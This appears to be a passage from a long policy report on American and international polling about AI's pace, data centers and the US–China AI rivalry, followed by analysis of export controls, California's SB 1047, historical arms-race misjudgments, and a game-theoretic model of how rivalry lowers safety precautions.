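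| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Build AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Build it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
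| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Fewer rules, to protect the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk | Do not accept it | Split |

Support for caution looks weaker when the question gives it a more serious downside. The Gallup and Axios Harris questions mentioned only delay. Fox News mentioned China only as a reason to hurry, so the 80% of voters who chose "careful" could have assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway, and the result doesn't measure how many would accept losing. Change Research did say that the lead might go to China, and a majority still favored stricter rules. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. But Swartz's article gives neither the percentages nor the exact wording for this question, and the company's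 full data is behind a sign-up. The majority could be 51% or 75%, so this finding is weaker evidence than the others.

The Politico poll is the strongest evidence that Americans would not readily give up the lead. In it, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize a lead over other countries.

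Change Research and Politico asked slightly different questions, however. A voter may want stricter rules and expect them to cause little delay, while "slow down" explicitly means a delay. The polls were also taken at different times. By the fall, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one because China would gain, which may have led his supporters to see the question in partisan terms. Only a survey that randomly assigns each wording to half of the same sample could separate these explanations.

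Small changes in wording can matter just as much when a question isn't a forced choice. In December 2024, Axios (2024) reported that three in five adults thought AI would have a positive impact on America's ability to compete with other countries. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China," and 5% said positive while 43% said negative (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opinion had soured in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the gap. People who answered "negative" to Annenberg's question could have meant that America will lose, or that the rivalry will become more dangerous. The center's press release described the question as being about US–China relations.

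### Polls with interested sponsors

TechNet, a technology industry group, released that December 2024 poll with the polling company Morning Consult. On the other side of the debate, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to be more cautious, surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few voters would oppose. In a June 2026 poll, the institute's question on testing AI models before release also mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

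*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors, musicians and writers who see AI as a threat to their work, paid for the survey. American Compass, which favors stricter controls on chip exports, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in May 2026. The resulting report, *Disfavored Nation* (American Compass, 2026), says that Americans see China as a rival or adversary, though 59% also thought that opening markets to China had been mostly positive.

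Sponsorship doesn't make these results false. The AI Policy Institute's 75% is close to what Fox News and Axios Harris found with milder wording. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, also had a stake in the subject, since it works to strengthen America's position in technology. The survey's main finding, that people want to keep the rules even if AI slows down, is more believable because it did little to support that mission.

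### Electricity, water and land

Many people also worry about AI's effects on their area, and this worry is partly separate from their opinion of the technology. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups hardly differed on data centers, with 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposing new ones in their area.

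In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Asked for their reasons in April, half of data center opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. About one in five worried about local quality of life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs.

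Those may not be the only reasons. Researchers at the University of Virginia compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants in a randomized experiment. They concluded in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people who evaluate a data center are also judging the AI industry.

The level of opposition to data centers depends on whether a poll offers a neutral answer. Gallup found 71% of Americans opposed, while Annenberg, polling at about the same time, found 49%. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, and 30% chose it. Support was 21% in Annenberg's poll and 27% in Gallup's, so most of the neutral group probably lean against data centers when they have to pick a side. Annenberg's question itself also didn't mention AI.

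Many people worry about their electricity bills, but they blame utility companies more often than data centers. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say their home energy costs have gone up* (2026) found that three-quarters of adults in March 2026 said their home energy costs had risen in recent years. The reason people blamed most often was utility companies' wish to make more money, which 64% called a major reason. Most thought data centers were at least a minor reason. Pew's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026) found that in January, 38% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought they were mostly good. More people thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%).

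People who have heard more about data centers like them less. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of those who had heard a lot said data centers were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The news may have changed their minds, or people who already had a data center planned nearby may have paid more attention to the news.

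### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

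Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. In 11 of them, including Canada, Britain, France and Germany, more people thought China led in AI than thought the United States did. The United States came first only at home and in Japan, India and Vietnam, according to Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in the 11 countries. That seems too strong, because Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40% chose China in Canada, Britain and France. Many of those who didn't choose China may have had no opinion.

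People who think China leads in AI do not necessarily want to use its products. People trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and American ones. Some strongly trusted Chinese models, while others strongly distrusted them.

Public First has asked Americans about AI's effect on society each year since 2024. In 2024, 39% expected AI to make society better and 34% expected it to make society worse. By 2026, the figures were 31% and 40%. People in India and Singapore remained optimistic. Yet optimism and anxiety can rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who felt nervous about these products rose to 52%.

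Public First didn't poll in China, and public data on Chinese opinion is scarce. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. They found that 80% agreed AI would do more good than harm, while 7.5% disagreed, and only 17% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. The students were also asked about a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, which 43% opposed and 35% favored. In 2023, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans favored a pause.

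The Chinese students were optimistic about AI, but about 85% still wanted the government to regulate it. In addition, 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Corvino and Li's survey doesn't represent Chinese opinion in general. Its respondents were young, highly educated people in Beijing, and many could expect to gain from AI. They volunteered through online forums open only to students and gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. Some may have been afraid to criticize official policy. That fear would matter most for the questions on regulation and cooperation, where the popular answer was also the government's position. The survey also predates DeepSeek's international success and didn't ask whether China needed to beat the United States.

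Some broader evidence also suggests that public pressure to slow AI down is weaker in China than in America. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 35% of Americans. A Beijing research group, the Center for Long-Term AI, found that about a third of its Chinese respondents supported some form of six-month pause. But these surveys provide little evidence of how Chinese people feel about the race.

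### Salience, stability and cost

Nearly two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was moving too quickly, but a poll on pace doesn't measure how much people care about the issue. The next month, Blue Rose Research, a political polling firm, showed people a series of short lists of issues and asked which mattered most on each, in a survey for America Is All In, a climate coalition. AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues, though it was gaining importance faster than any other, according to the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Most of the people who thought AI was moving too quickly therefore presumably cared more about other issues.

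Even voters who care a great deal about AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

Opinions about AI are also only moderately stable. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Average opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely moved. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people stayed in exactly the same order, from most to least favorable, even if the whole group had shifted. Some of the changes are probably noise, such as a person saying "somewhat" in March and "strongly" in July. Still, a poll on data centers can be out of date within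 months.

In June 2026, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (National Security Institute, 2026), run by University of Virginia researchers, asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical, and people who imagine a negotiation have a reason to start high. But the answers suggest that much of the opposition is conditional.

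The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found little sign that Americans would make large sacrifices to stay ahead of China. Most Democrats in its survey thought their lives would not get worse if China overtook the United States in power and influence, although most Republicans thought theirs would. The millions of American downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in early 2025 also suggest this reluctance, even though 72% of respondents to RAND's survey that spring rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

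Poll questions also rarely mention the downsides of slowing down. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research. This was the only one of the 13 areas covered in Annenberg's two 2026 surveys where optimists outnumbered pessimists. People who want AI to slow down might feel differently if that meant waiting longer for a treatment, but the questions on pace don't mention this trade-off.

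## Is the race with China real, and what has belief in it done?

Americans who want their country to win an AI race with China disagree about what winning would mean. China's published plans are mostly about getting AI widely used. Belief in the race has still shaped policy since 2017, most clearly the rules on selling chips. The effect of that belief on how much AI companies build is harder to isolate, because the companies would have customers even if China had no AI industry.

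### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017, China's State Council published a development plan for AI. The plan called for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" and for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, according to the translation cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and called for closer work between civilian and military researchers. Two months earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player of the board game Go. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called that match China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind.

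American fears of losing an AI race date from this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Technology companies soon began citing China to lawmakers. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Congress passed no such restrictions, but it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so the argument may have had little effect.

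The National Security Commission on AI had more influence. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the commission's warning that America's technological predominance was "under threat" and argues that such views could themselves be a risk if they feed a sense of an arms race. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of fivefold. Some of that growth would have come anyway, because the Pentagon had been using AI to analyze drone video since 2017.

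The export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of a policy that the rivalry caused, because the United States had no commercial reason to stop its companies from selling chips. Sellers now needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on the speed of its connections to other chips, and officials would usually refuse to grant one. The controls also covered equipment for making advanced chips.

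Fear of losing a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, only partly explains the US chip controls. The US had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020 on security grounds. Transformer reports that key officials became much more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the chip rule. Ordinary military rivalry would probably have led to some chip controls by itself.

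### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

Nvidia responded to the controls by designing the H800, a chip with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, a model that came close to the best American ones when it appeared on January 20, 2025. The release was a shock because, as Zhang (2026) recalls, Washington had assumed for years that the American lead was large and durable.

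*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how US lawmakers and Chinese state media drew opposite conclusions about US chip export controls from DeepSeek's R1 model. A US House committee took R1 as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. The website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, also celebrated but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

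Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that the race exists. The timing in January 2025 supports only part of this argument. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released R1, but his party had promised to do so six months earlier. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data center project the next day, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said afterward that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, but R1 can't have caused the decision. Investors at first expected DeepSeek's efficiency to reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

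DeepSeek's success also doesn't prove that the controls failed, although Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Scarcity does reward efficiency, but a lab that has learned to train with fewer chips can still do more with more of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

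In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan aims to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centers, discourage state AI laws and have the government buy more AI. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan, including when it argued for looser copyright rules on training data.

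Much of the plan's deregulation would probably have happened without China, because the administration has cut rules in many industries where no race is under way. The rivalry better explains the plan's effort to export American AI systems. It may also explain why a plan so strongly in favor of deregulation still recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

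Invoking China does not always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defense. It could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. These would include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to Chan Ho-him's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Foreigners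 could still use restricted models online through the developer's servers, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

This could be retaliation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to look for leverage of its own. In July 2026, the research firm Trivium China noted that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of its open models just as Washington was moving to keep them out.

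But China has given other reasons. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the revision as routine management that targets no particular country. China has kept such a list for decades, and the new draft also covers solar and biomedical technology. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the country used to rely on importing technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect. The draft also appeared while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety. China would probably have protected some of its AI technology even without American controls, much as the United States protects its own. The American example may have affected the timing and the choice of technologies.

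### The case that the race is real

The strongest argument for a race starts from the possibility that AI will take over AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, so even a small lead grows. The leader then uses its systems to design weapons, break into enemy networks and perhaps disable an opponent's nuclear forces. That gives it what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can catch up. If this is right, a country that is a few months behind at the wrong time could lose permanently.

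Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees with much of it. David Sacks also wants to win the race, but his idea of winning is closer to economic victory, which AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes from military victory.

| Advocate | What winning means | What it requires |
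|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States reaches superintelligence first | A trillion-dollar expansion of compute and power supply |
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies stays ahead and sets terms for others | Strict controls on chip sales to China |
| David Sacks | The world runs on American technology | Wide exports, including some chips for China |

The disagreement extends to chip exports. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while David Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, although by Sacks's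 definition selling chips is a way to win.

Some evidence for a race doesn't depend on superintelligence. The American and Chinese armed forces are both developing AI for uses such as finding targets and operating unmanned vehicles. Several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. Chinese labs are also close enough to American ones to make a contest plausible. Epoch AI has estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average.

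A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The evidence for the race among companies is stronger, because they sell similar products to the same customers and hire from one another.

None of this shows how a lead in AI models would become lasting power over another country. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will do the research and run the factories, which is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

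### The case that it is a "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, accepts that China wants to be a leading AI power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he disputes the narrower claim that it is racing to reach superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. He concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He calls it dangerous because China might start racing if it believed the United States already was.

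Chinese policy documents largely support him. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its headline targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful to everyone and give no single country a decisive advantage. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" toward it.

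Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China has also not pooled its compute in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably need to. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan centralizes control over where data centers go, but that is different from giving one lab all the chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways because of industry constraints and government policy.

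The critics also point to who benefits from the story. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang warned Congress about China's AI spending while running Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the rivalry as a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

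People with something to gain can still be right, and the other side has interests too. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The publication's editor and the article's author have both written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on this subject.

One reply to the critique is that Chinese leaders have used competitive language themselves. Abiri cites a 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a 2025 article in the *People's Daily* in which the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. Another reply is that Chinese interest in superintelligence has grown since 2025, particularly at Alibaba. Finally, a government planning a secret project wouldn't announce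 it in a Five-Year Plan, which is presumably why Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public."

Another problem is that the American controls may have helped produce the behavior that critics cite. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If China's emphasis on wide use is partly a response to this scarcity, it could change when Chinese chips improve.

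Official Chinese publications denying that there is a race are weaker evidence than the policy documents. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, for example, Liang (2026) hopes that the two powers can compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation. A government trying to get chip controls lifted would want foreigners to read the same thing. Targets for Chinese ministries are more informative because officials have to act on them.

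On balance, the public evidence supports a broad rivalry over technology and military power much better than a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, though it can't rule out such a sprint later.

### China in the campaign against SB 1047

Companies and investors used the race narrative against California's SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers that broke the rules.

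Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Opponents also said the bill would drive engineers out of California, discourage companies from releasing open-weight models and regulate something that should be left to the federal government.

Legislators heard the argument and passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message didn't mention China. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous in some settings. He may have had other, unstated reasons, including the wishes of a large industry in his state, but the public record doesn't show that fear of China decided the matter.

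A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign therefore delayed regulation and probably weakened it, but nobody can say how much talk about China contributed.

### Does dropping safety rules help a country win?

The campaigners' argument could be sound even if they had selfish reasons for making it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and evaluates it on its merits. It depends on three assumptions: that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to national security than weak oversight takes away. If any of these is false, sacrificing safety rules doesn't make the country safer.

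Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, citing Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI compute. Knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. The price of running a model of a given quality also fell 280-fold in two years.

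This is good evidence about the recent past, but it has some limits. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, partly because the best models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve. The lead on the Chatbot Arena was still 2.7% in March 2026. And Aschenbrenner claims that leads will start to grow once AI automates research, which past convergence can't disprove.

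Whether rules slow developers enough to matter depends on the rule. Suppose American labs lead by seven months. A rule that makes a lab test each finished model for one month before release reduces their lead in released models to six months and leaves it there, as long as the lab can train its next model during the test. A rule that slows all research by 10% is more serious because it shortens the lead by a tenth of a month every month, erasing it in 70 months, or just under six years. The lead would last longer if Chinese labs learn from American models, because they would then slow down too.

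Abiri's evidence that good regulation imposes little burden comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40% for companies that tested products under its supervision. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But these examples compare better regulation with worse, not with no regulation. Abiri also concedes that a 2010 law on American banks raised their costs by more than $50 billion a year.

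China was regulating AI before ChatGPT existed, though David Sacks defended the revocation of Biden's order by saying that China would "obviously not" impose similar rules on its own companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (drafted in 2023). Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, adds three developments from July 2026, on ethics, AI agents and humanlike AI. These rules differ from American proposals in that many are meant to control what the public sees.

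They have also slowed companies down. Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months in 2023. Abiri cites this as evidence that China is not a regulatory "wild west," but it also shows that a safety review can take almost as long as the whole American lead. Regulators often approved later Chinese models within weeks. By then, China had softened its draft rules, dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand that all output be true. Scholars attribute the change partly to competition with the United States, although China would probably have dropped the truth requirement anyway, because no chatbot could meet it.

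The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri argues that weak oversight helps criminals and hostile states get tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes it more likely that a country will deploy AI it can't control. Without security rules, a lab that gets ahead may have its model stolen. If Chinese labs are only months behind, that undermines the case for racing, but it also means American safety rules can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months unless China adopts similar ones.

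Abiri argues convincingly against the general claim that safety rules weaken a country's security, but the argument is less useful for judging a particular rule. A requirement to protect models from theft could strengthen the American lead, while a slow licensing system could reduce it with little benefit.

### Two earlier mistakes about a rival

American leaders have overestimated a rival's progress before. During the Second World War, they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the possibility in 1939, and scientists who had fled the Nazis pressed for an American program. Their fear was reasonable, since two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept the research small. Germany never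 achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

In November 1944, an American intelligence team called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were, but the American bomb program did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the program only because of the German threat, left that December. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit on moral grounds. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, later recalled telling an officer that the United States would not need to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July. By then the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union had given officials other reasons to finish.

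The second error was the "missile gap." After Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. President Eisenhower doubted that the United States was falling behind, partly because of secret spy-plane photographs that he couldn't publish. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In September 1961, new satellite photographs helped analysts lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number was probably four.

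Kennedy had already sped up missile production, and he didn't reverse that decision. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could propose without Congress tearing him apart. In 1967 McNamara said publicly that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The correction did limit the buildup, since the Air Force had wanted many more missiles.

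These cases don't show that fears about China are wrong, and historians remember them partly because the errors were so large. American officials have also underestimated a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most of them expected. The cases do suggest that correcting a mistake about China might not slow AI much. Chinese labs release many of their models, so Americans can check China's abilities far more easily than they could count Soviet missiles, though China's intentions are harder to check. AI companies also have a large market, which the bomb and missile programs lacked. If Washington decided that China was not racing to superintelligence, it might relax its chip controls or accept stricter safety rules, but Amazon and Google would still have customers waiting for computing capacity.

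## How can beliefs about a rival change how much risk each side takes?

A country that overestimates its rival may build too many weapons, as the United States did during the missile gap. In AI, the same mistake could lead a lab or a government to cut back on safety, because a rival might get ahead while it runs tests. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when this would happen and which beliefs would lead each side to take more or less risk. It can't predict what the United States and China will do, since nobody can measure most of the numbers involved.

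### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 how two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race, even if neither is foolish. He called this problem the security dilemma. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarizes it, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Suppose one country builds missiles to deter an attack. Its neighbor can't be sure why, so it builds missiles too, and the first country takes this as proof that the neighbor was dangerous all along.

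The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defense, and when the tools for each look alike. AI tools often do, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in someone else's. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles, while tests of AI abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

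### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

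A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
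- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and can expect about s − Δ.

Overtaking is better when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e, but a higher one would tempt the follower to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Under the paper's formula, with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At the same enmity, a leader who is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety without falling behind.

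The e in the formula is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to overtake. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, so whose enmity the formula uses makes no difference in their model. It could matter a great deal for real rivals, because how cautiously the leader acts would depend on how much it thinks the follower would mind losing.

### When the leader is wrong about its rival

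Armstrong and his co-authors assume that whatever a team knows about capabilities is correct, and mention uncertain information only as a possible refinement. Their formula can be extended to cover mistakes. Suppose again that enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.5, but the leader believes its lead is only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster. It would also have won at a safety level of 0.5, so its mistake added 40 percentage points of risk without improving its chance of winning.

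A mistake about the rival's hostility can do similar damage. Suppose the follower's enmity is 0.5 and the leader has a lead of 0.5. The leader can choose complete safety if it knows the follower's enmity, but if it thinks that enmity is 1, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster. An exaggerated belief that China wants to dominate the world could therefore make American labs less careful, even if they knew exactly how good Chinese models were.

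Overconfidence can be as dangerous as fear. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader believes its lead is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a follower that knows about the mistake can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. The chance of disaster is again about 90%. A real leader might notice the follower overtaking it and respond, but in this model each team chooses only once.

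### Information and the number of teams

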